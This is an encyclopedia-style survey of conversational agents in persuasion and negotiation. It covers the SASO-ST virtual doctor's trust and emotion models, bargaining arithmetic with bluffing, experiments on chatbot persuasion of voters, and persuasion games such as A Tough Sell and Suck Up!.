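# Persuasion and negotiation with conversational agents: characters that people must convince, and the ethics of machines that persuade

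## Background: persuading, bargaining and the agents involved

Conversational agents are computer programs that converse with people in speech or writing. Since the early 2000s, researchers and game designers have used them to play characters whom a person must persuade or bargain with. Agents are now also used to change what people believe, what they give to charity or what terms they accept. Older agents follow rules that their designers wrote by hand. Most newer agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it receives.

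*Virtual Humans for non-team interaction training*, by Traum, Swartout and colleagues, describes an exercise in which a soldier plays an army captain who has to persuade a doctor to move a clinic that a planned military operation could damage. Ideally the captain does this without using force or threats and without revealing the operation. The doctor is a virtual human, an animated character that converses with a person and has modelled goals, beliefs and emotions. In one sample dialogue, the captain announces orders to move the clinic, then admits under questioning that an attack is coming, and the doctor refuses and leaves. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *SASO-ST* page, 72 users held over 190 dialogues with this character.

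*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and roughly a third of that shift remained a month later.

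In the clinic, the human is the persuader and the machine is the persuadee, the party whose mind is to change. The election experiment swaps these roles, which changes what success means. Persuading a virtual doctor changes only the state of a program, so what matters is what the trainee learned in the process, whereas persuading a voter changes a real person's opinion, perhaps through a false claim. In bargaining, each party can be both persuader and persuadee within one conversation, since each tries to shift the other's demands.

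### Persuasion, negotiation and deception

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) uses a wider definition from social psychology, the intentional shaping of other people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. The wider definition suits this field better because a fundraiser cares about what people do as well as what they think. It also requires intention, so a weather report that changes someone's plans does not count as persuasion.

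In *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues define negotiation broadly, as dialogue that aims at an agreement between parties who see their interests, their beliefs or their ways of reaching a shared end as diverging. Because it includes beliefs, this definition overlaps with persuasion. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished the two more sharply in 1995, when they sorted human dialogue into six types: persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, information-seeking, deliberation and quarrelling. As Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney summarise the scheme in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, a persuasion dialogue starts from conflicting points of view, and each participant tries to get the other to endorse or give up some statement. A negotiation dialogue starts from conflicting interests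 and a need to cooperate, and each participant tries to get the best deal available.

Bargaining, unlike persuasion, can end in agreement without changing what anyone believes. Someone who has fairly lost an argument now accepts a statement that they did not accept before, while someone who has made a deal may have agreed only because the terms were better than no deal.

Real conversations shift between persuasion and negotiation. The captain who tells the doctor that the clinic is unsafe is trying to persuade. When the doctor replies that the clinic needs proper supplies, they have something to bargain over, and a better captain would have made an offer. Greenwood and colleagues also tabulate when each type of dialogue can arise, given what the parties want at the outset. Negotiation appears in their tables only when two actions are under discussion, because a single yes-or-no action leaves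 nothing to trade.

Deception can enter either kind of dialogue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An attempt that fools nobody is therefore not deception, but a speaker can deceive by saying something true that suggests something untrue. Some philosophers loosen the definition to require only that the deceiver lack the belief that the claim is true. Under this definition, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and convinces a friend that it is, has deceived the friend if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The looser definition therefore includes persuaders who do not care whether their claims are true. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational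 persuasion, but according to the same encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they disagree on whether its defining feature is trickery, pressure or bypassing reason, and some doubt that anyone can define it at all.

### A bargaining problem in numbers

Most research on negotiating agents uses multi-issue bargaining, a task in which the parties must settle several items at once and value them differently. Gratch and colleagues call it a de facto standard for teaching and research, because a few numbers are enough to create many different situations.

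Suppose two dealers, Ana and Ben, have to divide four lamps and four clocks. Ana values each lamp at 5 points and each clock at 2, while Ben values each lamp at 2 and each clock at 5. The obvious fair answer is for each to take two lamps and two clocks, which gives each of them 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 points, or 28 in total.

They can do much better if Ana trades her two clocks for Ben's two lamps. Each of them loses 4 points and gains 10, ending with 20 points instead of 14. Ana then has all the lamps and Ben has all the clocks. No other division gives one of them more points without giving the other fewer, a property that economists call Pareto efficiency.

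Negotiation researchers call a problem like this integrative. If Ana and Ben had valued the items identically, every point one gained would have been a point the other lost, and the problem would have been distributive. Unskilled negotiators often assume a problem is distributive when it isn't. This error, called fixed-pie bias, leads people to the 14–14 split.

In this example, each dealer also has a fallback option, which is what they get if the talks fail. This is called a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A third dealer has offered Ana a deal worth 15 points, while Ben's best alternative is worth 4.

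| Division | Ana's points | Ben's points | Joint points | Ana's gain over her fallback | Ben's gain over his fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps and two clocks each | 14 | 14 | 28 | −1 | 10 |
| Ana all lamps, Ben all clocks | 20 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| Ana all lamps and one clock | 22 | 15 | 37 | 7 | 11 |
| Ana all lamps and two clocks | 24 | 10 | 34 | 9 | 6 |

Ana would now reject the even split, because she does better with no deal. Only eight of the 25 possible divisions leave both dealers better off than no deal, and these form the zone of possible agreement. The fallback options also change what looks fair inside the zone. Trading all the lamps for all the clocks still gives each side 20 points, but that is 16 more than Ben's fallback and only 5 more than Ana's, so Ana has grounds to ask for a clock or two as well. Each clock she gets adds 2 points to her total and takes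 5 from Ben's.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, expresses these ideas in symbols. If a deal is worth u₁ to the first party and that party's fallback is worth b₁, the party's surplus is s₁ = u₁ − b₁. The total pie is the sum of the two surpluses, P = s₁ + s₂, and the first party's pie share is s₁ / P. Value creation means enlarging P, and value claiming means enlarging one's own share of it. In the table, as Ana goes from no clocks to two, her share rises from 24 to 60 per cent while the pie shrinks from 21 points to 15, which shows that a negotiator can gain by claiming a larger share even when doing so destroys value.

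These calculations require knowing both parties' numbers, but in most versions of the task each party knows only its own values and fallback, and has to estimate the other's from what the other says and offers. This makes bluffing useful. If we ignore Ana's outside offer and start from the even split, Ben could pretend to value lamps highly and offer to give one up only in exchange for both of Ana's clocks. Ana would go from 14 points to 15 and may well accept, while Ben would get 22. Had she known that he hardly cared for lamps, she could have held out for 20. Gratch and colleagues describe a purer form of this bluff, in which a negotiator claims to value an item that is worth nothing to them and then "concedes" it in exchange for something they want.

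Ana can bluff too. If she says her outside offer is worth 21 points, all the lamps (20 points) no longer seem like enough, and Ben can add a clock and still do much better than his own fallback. Full honesty is risky for both of them, because a party that reveals its preferences and learns nothing in return can easily be exploited. But if neither reveals anything, they may never find the trade of lamps for clocks. Much of the skill of negotiating is judging how much to disclose and when.

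Philosophers disagree about whether such a bluff is a lie. A false "That is the highest I can go" fits the dictionary definition. But the philosopher Thomas Carson, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that lying requires the speaker to vouch for the truth of the statement. Two experienced negotiators who both expect false figures are not vouching for theirs. This excuse depends on both sides knowing the custom, and a novice facing an experienced bargainer does not know it.

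### How an agent arrives at a reply

A scripted agent follows hand-written rules for its replies and decisions, and it works in stages. In the clinic exercise, software first turns the captain's speech into text and the text into a formal description of its content. The program then looks for a close enough match in a list of states and actions that the designers have written into the doctor's model of the world. It also classifies the utterance's conversational move as an assertion, question, order, request or suggestion. Then it updates the doctor's internal state and selects a response.

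When the captain says that the place is unsafe and that the army cannot protect it, the program records this as an assertion that the patients are in danger. The doctor's stored beliefs do not include this danger, so the captain's credibility drops, and so does the doctor's trust score, a number that affects whether the doctor agrees. The program also finds that a planned attack would make the assertion true, so it has the doctor ask next whether the captain is going to attack. Some of the choices involve chance, so the same remark can get different answers. A designer can still check the record to find which step made the doctor refuse.

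A language-model agent has no such list of moves. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple agent. A fixed text, the system prompt, sets the model's role and goal. The other party's message follows, and the model generates a reply. The model kept no memory between turns, so the software included the whole conversation so far in each input. In the study, one copy of the model argued that climate change is real and another played a sceptic.

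Designers of scripted agents adjust numbers to make a character harder to persuade. The researchers instead rewrote the sceptic's system prompt, describing it first as not entirely sure about climate change and later as very sceptical and difficult to convince. The chance that the sceptic would change its mind fell by 48 per cent on average between the soft version and the moderate one, and by a further 73 per cent between the moderate version and the hard one. But the prompt does not specify which argument will succeed, and a designer cannot trace a concession back to a rule, as one can with the virtual doctor.

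Developers can put some of that structure back. Zhu and colleagues tested models both unmodified and with two added modules, one that tracks what the other side seems to want and one that sets goals and tactics for each round.

Before an agent works by itself, researchers often run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls an agent that participants believe is automatic. Gratch and colleagues developed a negotiating character this way. Two operators shared the controls, choosing among more than 10,000 prepared utterances as well as postures and gestures, while software produced the voice and finer movements. The operators followed guidelines that the team meant to automate later, such as revealing only a minor preference at first and then matching whatever the participant disclosed. The method lets a team test a bargaining policy before anyone has solved speech understanding.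 The results are evidence of how people behave towards such a character, but provide little evidence about whether software could play the part unaided.

### Measuring persuasion and bargaining

In the usual persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to the agent, and rate their agreement again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with UK adults and political statements, in conversations of two to ten turns. The effect is the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the persuaded group ends at 58 on a 100-point scale and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Researchers need the control group because ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the argument. In the later experiments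 of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group talk to a chatbot about a neutral topic, so that talking to a machine could not by itself explain the difference.

An average shift of 8 points may mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse. In the 2025 experiments, a model told to rely on facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one simply told to persuade, but the difference was only 2.26 points (10.60 against 8.34). Studies in which a machine is being persuaded often use a cruder test, as when Breum and colleagues asked the sceptic for a yes or a no.

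Some researchers measure behaviour because people can give a rating without committing to anything. In the 2026 experiments, one group of participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. An effect of one percentage point means that people gave an extra penny on average. The average donation reflects both the share of people who gave anything and the amount that donors gave. Earlier work had found that an agent's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, so a shift on an opinion scale is weak evidence that anybody will act. The same team contacted participants again months later to see how much of the effect had lasted.

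Bargaining outcomes can be scored directly, but no single number is enough. Researchers report the points that one party earned, the points that both earned together and the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Joint points can show a failure that neither side notices. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer at the end of a negotiation course, and even these pairs reached, on average, only 87 per cent of the highest possible joint score.

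The deal rate also matters, because an average over completed deals leaves out the negotiations that failed. Suppose that one agent in Ana's position always settles for 20 points, while a tougher one gets 24 from half its partners but scares off the other half and is left with the fallback of 15. The tougher agent does better among completed deals, but it averages 19.5 over all its negotiations. The same caution applies to a finding in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a competition between language-model agents. Agents with more dominant instructions earned more points when they reached a deal, but the two sides created less value together.

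That competition also scored the counterpart's subjective value, roughly how satisfied the other side was with the negotiation. Points don't measure this satisfaction, which may not matter much in a one-off sale, but a buyer who feels cheated may not come back.

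## How a virtual human decides whether to be convinced

Doctor Perez, the doctor in the clinic exercise, is the central character of SASO-ST (Stability and Support Operations – Simulation and Training), a prototype that researchers at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies built with US Army funding. Perez had to be able to refuse the trainee, whereas the institute's earlier virtual humans played soldiers on the trainee's side who shared the trainee's goals and objected only when they found a flaw in an order.

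To see how a reluctant doctor might behave, the designers gave pairs of people short briefings and had them act out the two parts. *Teaching Negotiation Skills through Practice and Reflection with Virtual Humans* (Core, Traum and colleagues, 2006) quotes from these sessions. One doctor kept the talk on the army's role in the coming battle for more than ten turns. Another disputed the captain's facts, insisting "I'm not in danger." A third accepted the danger and offered to go in exchange for medical supplies. The designers wrote a strategy for each behaviour (avoid, attack and negotiate), then had to specify what would make the virtual doctor switch between them.

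### The plan behind the objections

The doctor's objections come from a plan, which the program stores as a network of actions. Each action has effects and preconditions that must hold before it can work. Running the clinic where it stands has five preconditions: the clinic, the patients and the supplies must be there, the patients must be safe, and the doctor must remain neutral in the conflict. The network also records which actions would undo a precondition. For example, cooperating with the captain could end the doctor's neutrality. The program finds objections to a proposal by searching the network for unmet preconditions and for actions that would undo a precondition.

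Outcomes that matter in themselves have a utility between −100 and +100, and other states inherit utility from the outcomes they make more or less likely. Gratch and Marsella's *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* gives the example of a virtual doctor who believes that morphine would hasten a dying boy's death. For this doctor, a hastened death has a utility of −100, and approval of the treatment has no utility of its own but inherits −50 because it makes that death more likely.

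The probabilities follow a simple rule, which Gratch and Marsella, in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, set out. For an action that nobody has started yet,

P(effect) = P(the action works if tried) × P(someone intends it) × P(precondition 1) × P(precondition 2) × …

Multiplying in this way treats the preconditions as independent, which Gratch and Marsella accepted as a first approximation. Preconditions are often linked, since one missing convoy could mean neither supplies nor transport.

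An example with invented numbers shows why some arguments sway the doctor more than others. Suppose the doctor values treating patients at the new site at 100 points and the harm of moving critically ill people at −30. Treatment there requires supplies, transport and safety from the fighting, which the doctor considers 20, 50 and 80 per cent likely, respectively. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The move is then worth 100 × 0.08 − 30 = −22 points, so the doctor opposes it.

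Guaranteeing safety at the new site would add only 2 points to that total, while guaranteeing transport would add 8 and guaranteeing supplies would add 32. Fixing the bottleneck in a plan raises the total most, so a captain has more to gain from addressing supplies than from praising the new site's safety.

### What a remark commits the speaker to

Whether a promise of supplies changes that 20 per cent depends on how the program treats speech. In many earlier computer models of dialogue, an assertion directly changed what the participants believed or intended. Traum and colleagues deliberately left this out of their model. Someone who asserts a claim becomes socially committed to it, but the program does not immediately infer whether the speaker believes it or whether the listener should. The captain can therefore lie, and the doctor can hear a promise without counting on it.

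Other conversational moves create obligations. A question obliges the listener to address it, a request to consider it, and an order to carry it out. Only a superior can give orders, and the doctor is outside the captain's chain of command, so an order from the captain to the doctor binds only the captain.

Traum, Swartout and colleagues explain in *A Virtual Human Dialogue Model for Non-Team Interaction* that these rules make the doctor's question about an attack hard to answer. If the captain says yes, this gives away the operation and shows that the captain's goals conflict with the doctor's. Saying no is a lie, which will damage the captain's credibility if the doctor discovers it. Evading the question may leave an obligation unmet, although explaining that the information is secret partly meets it.

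The doctor also needs to be able to evade questions. The program ordinarily steers a conversation back to its subject after too many irrelevant remarks in a row, but it doesn't do this when the doctor is avoiding a subject, because his goal is then to change the topic.

### How emotion selects a strategy

The doctor's choice of strategy depends on a model of emotion called EMA, for Emotion and Adaptation. EMA follows appraisal theory, the view in psychology that emotions arise from how people judge events in relation to their goals. The model interprets what is happening and rates each significant event on how desirable and how likely the outcome is, who deserves the credit or blame, whether the character can control it, and whether it might change without the character's help. It then converts each event's ratings into an emotion of some type and strength, combines these emotions into an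 overall state, and picks a way of coping.

EMA's emotion labels include "hope" for a desirable outcome that may happen, "fear" for an undesirable one that may happen, and "anger" for an undesirable one that is somebody else's fault. EMA keeps a plan's good and bad prospects separate, whereas a conventional decision model would average them into one expected value. The same goal can therefore produce hope and fear at once, and the conversation can shift the character's focus to either.

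Coping can change the situation or only the character's view of it. A character with some control tends to act, plan or look for information. A character with little control over a situation that seems unlikely to change may lower its estimate of a threat (denial), care less about the goal at stake, or shift the blame. These responses change the interpretation that produced the emotion, and the cycle starts again.

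In SASO-ST, the doctor also appraises the negotiation itself. When the captain brings up moving the clinic, the program adds negotiating about the move to the doctor's plans as an action. It calculates the harm and benefit of this action by adding up the strongly undesirable and strongly desirable effects of the move. It uses a crude rule to estimate the chance that the negotiation will succeed, raising that chance as the captain keeps talking about the move.

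At first the move's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, but the captain looks unlikely to succeed, so the doctor feels only mild fear and avoids the topic. If the captain persists without offering anything, the move begins to look unavoidable. The doctor then becomes angry, stops changing the subject and attacks the proposal. To make the move attractive, the captain has to offer concessions, which raise its benefits, give the doctor hope and lead the doctor to negotiate.

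### Three tallies of trust

A concession in words is only a commitment, and trust determines whether the doctor turns it into a belief. Traum and colleagues calculate trust as a linear combination of three running tallies:

trust = (a × solidarity) + (b × credibility) + (c × familiarity)

Solidarity rises when the captain asserts or demands something that fits the doctor's goals and falls when the captain expresses a contrary goal. Credibility rises with each assertion that is consistent with the doctor's beliefs and falls with each one that contradicts them. Familiarity measures whether the captain follows the norms of politeness. The weights a, b and c set how much each measure counts, but Traum and colleagues give no values for them.

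Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 0.5 for solidarity, 0.3 for credibility and 0.2 for familiarity, and that every tally starts at 2 and moves by 1 at a time. Trust then starts at 2.0. A hostile demand lowers it by 0.5 and a polite greeting raises it by 0.2, so five greetings make up for two hostile demands. Any linear formula allows such trade-offs, so in principle enough courtesy could win the trust of a doctor who disbelieves everything the captain says. People may not work like that, since a single proven lie can end a negotiation however charming the liar has been.

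The credibility tally tracks whether the captain's statements agree with what the doctor already believes, even if those beliefs are false. The captain therefore loses credibility by truthfully reporting a danger the doctor doesn't know about and gains it by repeating one of the doctor's mistaken beliefs.

Trust in turn affects how the virtual human values a plan. In the invented example of the move, suppose the captain promises supplies. A trusting doctor might raise the probability of having them from 20 to 80 per cent, which lifts the value of the move from −22 to +2. A distrustful doctor might raise it only to 30 per cent and still value the move at −18. The trainee has to infer this from the doctor's speech and gestures, whereas the game *A Tough Sell* displays a trust bar.

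### Two conversations with Doctor Perez

In the failed dialogue described earlier, the captain treats the doctor like a subordinate. Traum and colleagues printed the program's own record of which remarks did the damage. The version in *A Virtual Human Dialogue Model for Non-Team Interaction* adds the doctor's changes of strategy and one further loss of solidarity near the end. Applying the invented weights to that record gives these figures:

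| What the captain does | What falls | Trust afterwards (invented scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the conversation | Nothing | 2.0 |
| Confirms that the clinic is to move | Solidarity | 1.5 |
| Says that the place is unsafe | Credibility | 1.2 |
| Admits that an attack is planned | Solidarity | 0.7 |
| Insists that the move is very important | Solidarity | 0.2 |

After the first loss, the doctor avoids the subject and points to the patients. After the admission, he asks for supplies, then turns to attack, saying that too many patients are in critical condition to move. The captain presses harder but offers no help, so the doctor calls the captain the threat and ends the meeting.

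The successful dialogue begins only slightly better. The captain adds an introduction and a "very nice to meet you", which raises familiarity, and says the orders are to "assist" in moving the clinic somewhere safer. But the captain then makes the same two remarks, confirming the move and calling the place unsafe, which lowers trust to 1.4 on the invented scale. The doctor asks the same question about an attack.

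This time the captain declines to disclose more and says that staying will be a problem. The doctor objects that the army's bombs are killing people, and the captain replies that the army is trying to help them too. The record shows that this reply raises solidarity, because it names a shared goal, and makes the doctor lose control of the topic. He therefore stops avoiding the move and starts attacking it.

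The switch to attack helps the captain, even though it looks like a setback, because the doctor stops complaining about the war in general and lists specific obstacles the captain can address. The program drops an objection once the doctor no longer considers it a problem. The captain offers transport, local people to help with the move, and then supplies, and solidarity rises with each offer. The doctor then starts negotiating and asks for antibiotics and plasma before any move. The captain agrees, promises to see to it personally, and gets the deal. Trust ends at 4.4 on the invented scale.

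The record also shows a gain in "interdependence" when the doctor makes the request, though the published formula has no such term. The captain gets the doctor's consent without ever answering the doctor about the attack, which is how the exercise was designed.

### A second character and a third option

The first version of Perez could consider only one proposal, whether to move the clinic, from one person. *Multi-party, Multi-issue, Multi-strategy Negotiation for Multi-modal Virtual Agents* (Traum, Marsella and colleagues, 2008) describes a successor, SASO-EN, which adds a second virtual human, a village elder named al-Hassan. The captain wants the clinic out of the marketplace and preferably near the US base, while the doctor and the elder would rather keep it where it is. A third option, an old hospital in the centre of the village, is nobody's favourite because it needs so much work,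 but it could be made acceptable to everyone.

Each character now keeps a separate level of trust for each of the others and a separate strategy for each location. The designers also expanded the set of strategies to seven:

| Strategy | When the program selects it | What the character does |
|---|---|---|
| Find issue | There is no current topic | Asks for a topic or proposes one |
| Avoid | Utility is negative and control is high | Changes the subject, makes small talk or tries to leave |
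| Attack | Utility and potential are negative and control is low | Points out flaws or blames the person who raised the topic |
| Negotiate | Utility is negative but potential is positive | Points out flaws, suggests remedies and makes conditional offers |
| Advocate | Utility is positive | Argues for the plan, answers objections and seeks commitments |
| Success | Everyone is committed to the plan and trust is at least moderate | Settles the details and takes friendly leave |
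| Failure | Trust is very low and the character is committed against the plan | Treats the matter as closed and withdraws |

Control is the character's ability to avoid a topic. The program counts how often the others mention the topic, and the character loses control once the count passes a set number. Utility is a plan's value under current expectations, including how much the character trusts any promises. Potential is the value the plan would have if everyone did their part.

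Traum and colleagues explain the last two with a shopping trip. Bob needs Mary's car to buy groceries. The utility of his plan depends on how likely he thinks she is to lend it, and a promise from her raises that likelihood if he trusts her. The plan's potential is its utility if she were certain to lend the car. In the invented clinic example, the move had a utility of −22. If supplies and transport were both certain, its utility would be 100 × 0.8 − 30 = 50. Because this potential is positive, the doctor can negotiate. A trusted promise of supplies raises the utility to +2, so the doctor can become an advocate.

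More than one strategy can fit the same situation, so the program follows a fixed order. It first looks for a topic, then uses utility, potential and control to choose among avoiding, attacking, negotiating and advocating. Commitments for or against the plan lead to success or failure.

A character's posture gives the trainee a clue to his current strategy. Perez crosses his arms when avoiding a topic and puts both hands on his hips when attacking. The elder, whose gestures the designers chose to suit a different culture, holds one wrist behind his back when attacking.

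Two sample dialogues show the importance of potential. In both, the captain announces orders to move the clinic to a camp near the base, meets resistance, and insists in identical words that the clinic must leave the area. In the failed dialogue, the captain then repeats the orders, ignores the elder's plea to protect the town, and loses so much trust that both characters refuse. In the successful one, the captain instead asks whether they would consider moving downtown.

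Both characters see potential in the old hospital, so they stop attacking the idea and start naming conditions. The elder wants better access to water, and the captain offers to dig a well. The doctor needs medical supplies, which the captain agrees to deliver. The captain also offers generators to make up for the lack of power. The plan now has positive utility for the elder, who urges the doctor to accept it. When the doctor objects to the condition of the building, the elder promises to renovate it.

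### Testing the theory inside the doctor

The designers of Perez, a virtual doctor, had to define trust and specify how much of it a negotiator needs before making demands, details that a textbook can leave out. Their theory can therefore be inspected. Core and colleagues built a tool that lets trainees return to any point in a finished conversation and ask the doctor questions from a list of 110. When asked why the talks failed, he replies that he no longer trusted the captain, and his answer to a further question shows that solidarity had fallen. While connecting this tool, the team found errors in the doctor's model of physical actions. Army instructors who saw the prototype found the long list of questions awkward.

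The evidence that the whole system works is weaker. When *A Virtual Human Dialogue Model for Non-Team Interaction* was written, more than 50 people had tried the system, most of them several times. Traum and colleagues had not fully analysed the results, but they reported that most people failed to convince the doctor in their first session and generally succeeded after a little coaching, such as advice to build trust before arguing.

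This result shows that the doctor responds to differences in how people talk to him, which is an achievement for a character that has to understand free speech. But it is weak evidence about persuasion, because the coaches taught people the principles that the designers had built into the doctor. The improvement may show only that people can learn a program's rules once somebody explains them. There was also no comparison group to show how much people would have improved just by trying again.

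The doctor's evasiveness also makes it harder to judge whether he has understood. Traum and colleagues acknowledge that a character who is avoiding or attacking a topic can naturally ignore what was said and complain about something else, so some failures of comprehension cause no trouble. But a trainee who gets an irrelevant answer cannot tell whether the doctor disliked the remark or the program failed to understand it.

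The 2008 tests were no more conclusive. Traum and colleagues found that people succeeded with the two characters about as often as they had with the earlier system at a similar stage of development. They left open whether the characters decide as people would in their place, and whether practising with them improves how well people negotiate. Researchers later studied the effect of practice with BiLAT, another army negotiation trainer. The 2008 characters also had little ability to propose or respond to new bargains, so a trainee might fail with an inventive offer when an expected one would have succeeded.

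The rules contain value judgements as well as psychology. Core and colleagues also built an automated tutor to review a typical failed conversation. When the captain honestly confirms that the clinic is to move, the tutor lists this as an error because it admits to a goal that the doctor does not share. That may be sound tactical advice, but the designers decided that openness about a disagreement should count against the speaker. Another team could use the same mechanism to reward candour, and users would learn a different lesson.

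The role-play sessions and the negotiation research the team drew on give the three basic strategies some independent support, but they do not establish how large the weights should be or whether trust adds up linearly. Testing those choices would require comparing the doctor's reactions, remark by remark, with those of many people playing the same part. *Common Strategy Patterns of Persuasion* (To, Nasihati Gilani and Traum, 2023), a later study from the institute, classifies what human persuaders said while trying to get virtual townspeople to flee an approaching wildfire. Some of the townspeople were stubborn, and others were cooperative or compliant.

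## Games in which the player must talk a character round

*A Tough Sell*, a 2014 browser game, reached many more people than Doctor Perez did. Visitors to free gaming websites had played it about 13,000 times by 2016. The player is the evil queen from *Snow White*, disguised as an old woman at the dwarfs' door, and has to get Snow White to eat a poisoned apple. This is the queen's third attempt at murder, so Snow White has reason to be suspicious (Lessard, 2014).

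The game came out of LabLabLab, a research project on alternatives to the menus of prepared lines that most video games use for conversation. The player types the old woman's lines, and a scripted agent answers as Snow White. *Designing Natural-Language Game Conversations* (Lessard, 2016) describes the rules behind the answers. Snow White's trust is a single integer, which the player sees as a bar. Good remarks fill the bar, threats and contradictions empty it, and she eats the apple once it is full. A second bar shows her patience, which drains as the conversation goes on, and she closes the door when it runs out.

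With one number instead of Perez's three tallies, the program cannot represent a Snow White who likes the old woman but doesn't believe her.

### Splitting a conflict into smaller ones

To decide which remarks should move the trust bar, Lessard used an idea from Jean-Louis Dessalles, who models everyday argument. A cognitive conflict occurs when two people discover that they hold opposite attitudes to the same proposition. Here the queen wants Snow White to eat the apple, and Snow White thinks it dangerous to accept food from a stranger. Lessard broke this conflict into smaller ones and listed moves that would resolve or aggravate each of them. Some of them are:

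| What Snow White believes | Moves that help the queen | Moves that hurt the queen |
|---|---|---|
| The old woman is a stranger | Pretending to be a travelling apple seller, to be lost or to have lost her memory | Pretending to be a neighbour or relative, or revealing who she is |
| Her stepmother is trying to kill her | Saying that the stepmother is dead or wants to make amends | None listed |
| The dwarfs mean well when they warn her about strangers | Praising the dwarfs, or suggesting that they keep her as a domestic slave | Insulting the dwarfs |

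The player can change the third belief either by praising the dwarfs, which presumably makes the visitor seem friendly, or by suggesting that they exploit Snow White, which gives her a reason to ignore their advice.

Each entry in the table is a conversational move that players can word in many ways. "Oh, poor thing" and "This is so unfair" both count as sympathising. The program matches the player's words to a move and gives the reply that the designers wrote for it. Players can take the smaller conflicts in any order, although some moves depend on earlier success. For example, claiming good intentions works only if Snow White already trusts the visitor a little.

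Lessard calls this kind of challenge a conversational puzzle, in which the player has to find the right moves and the designer has fixed the possible solutions in advance. If a character hands over a key to anyone who asks for it, the puzzle has only one step. *SimHamlet*, a later LabLabLab game, requires more steps. A gravedigger repeats the official story that a snake killed the old king. To get him to confess what he knows, the player has to question the story or remark on his nervousness, learn that he has received threats, and then point out that everyone involved is dead.

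One recorded game of *A Tough Sell* shows how trust accumulates. Snow White asks the visitor who she is. The player ignores the question and offers a fresh, juicy apple. Snow White agrees that it looks fresh, and trust rises by one point. The player then warns her that her stepmother is nearby. Snow White already knows about the plot but thanks the visitor anyway, which adds another point. The warning is true, since the visitor is the stepmother, so the player has deceived Snow White without lying. The player next calls the stepmother a hag for trying to kill such a sweet girl, then talks of punching her, and each remark earns a point.

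The player has gained four points without explaining who the old woman is or giving any evidence that the apple is safe. Snow White has responded to sympathy and a common enemy, which is believable for a lonely girl. But the scoring is coarse, since talk of a punch earns as many points as a warning about a murderer.

### Undeserved wins

Players gave *A Tough Sell* an average of 3.4 out of 5. Many enjoyed thinking up ways to deceive Snow White, and one wrote that they "would kill an innocent girl to satisfy my vanity again". Players commonly complained that the game was too easy and that Snow White misunderstood what they typed. They were most annoyed when a misunderstanding raised her trust for no good reason.

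Lessard's classification of errors explains how this happens. Sometimes the program correctly detects that it has no answer to a remark, and Snow White makes a general comment about her situation, which also works as a hint. Sometimes it has a suitable answer but doesn't recognise the player's wording. The player loses an opportunity, but Snow White fills in with the same kind of comment. The worst error is matching a remark to the wrong move, because the program then continues as if the match were correct. In one conversation Snow White denies having a stepmother and, two questions later, says that her stepmother wants to kill her. If the wrong move is helpful, the player gains trust by accident.

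Players complained about winning by accident, which suggests that they wanted the outcome to depend on what they had said. A trainee would need the same from a virtual human.

LabLabLab's next game, *SimProphet* (2015), gave players more to invent. The player is a prophet who must convert Ambar, a Sumerian shepherd, and his sheep. Ambar asks how the new religion explains the world, how its followers worship and what it forbids, and the player makes up the answers. When one player says that birds will eat the bodies of the faithful, Ambar replies that a "classy god" would not allow it. The designers had only provided a slot for whatever the player said about the body after death, and had written nothing about birds, so Ambar could repeat the doctrine but hardly evaluate it.

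Lessard describes conversion in *SimProphet* as mostly a pretext for a comic exchange. Players still rated the game 3.6 over about 12,500 plays, slightly higher than *A Tough Sell*, and the funny excerpts they shared included almost as many accidental jokes as intended ones. Such ratings measure entertainment and are poor evidence that a character responds to persuasion as a person would.

### Characters that can answer anything

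A language-model agent can respond to almost any remark, including ones its designers never imagined. In *Suck Up!*, by the studio Proxima, the player is a vampire who must persuade people to let him into their homes. According to EarlyGame's *Girlfriend Simulator, Suck Up & More*, the player has a short time at each door, and every neighbour has a different personality. Players speak or type, and a remote server generates the reply. The Magic Rain's *‘Suck Up!’ Is A Vampire Game That Uses A.I* reports that Proxima chose a server because it considered home computers too weak to run the model. Each reply uses up one of the player's tokens.

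In *AI2U*, the player is a prisoner who must persuade an obsessively affectionate captor to let them leave. The game grew out of a 2023 demo that went viral, and it was still in early access, on sale but unfinished, when Lords of Gaming covered it in *PAX East 2025* (2025). According to the developer's description on Steam's *AI2U* page, the game combines free conversation with escape-room puzzles, and its characters "make their own twisted judgments". When Gaming Cypher's reviewer played, a captor stabbed the player's character to death for ignoring her, though the reviewer also suspected that scripted events were prompting some of the dialogue.

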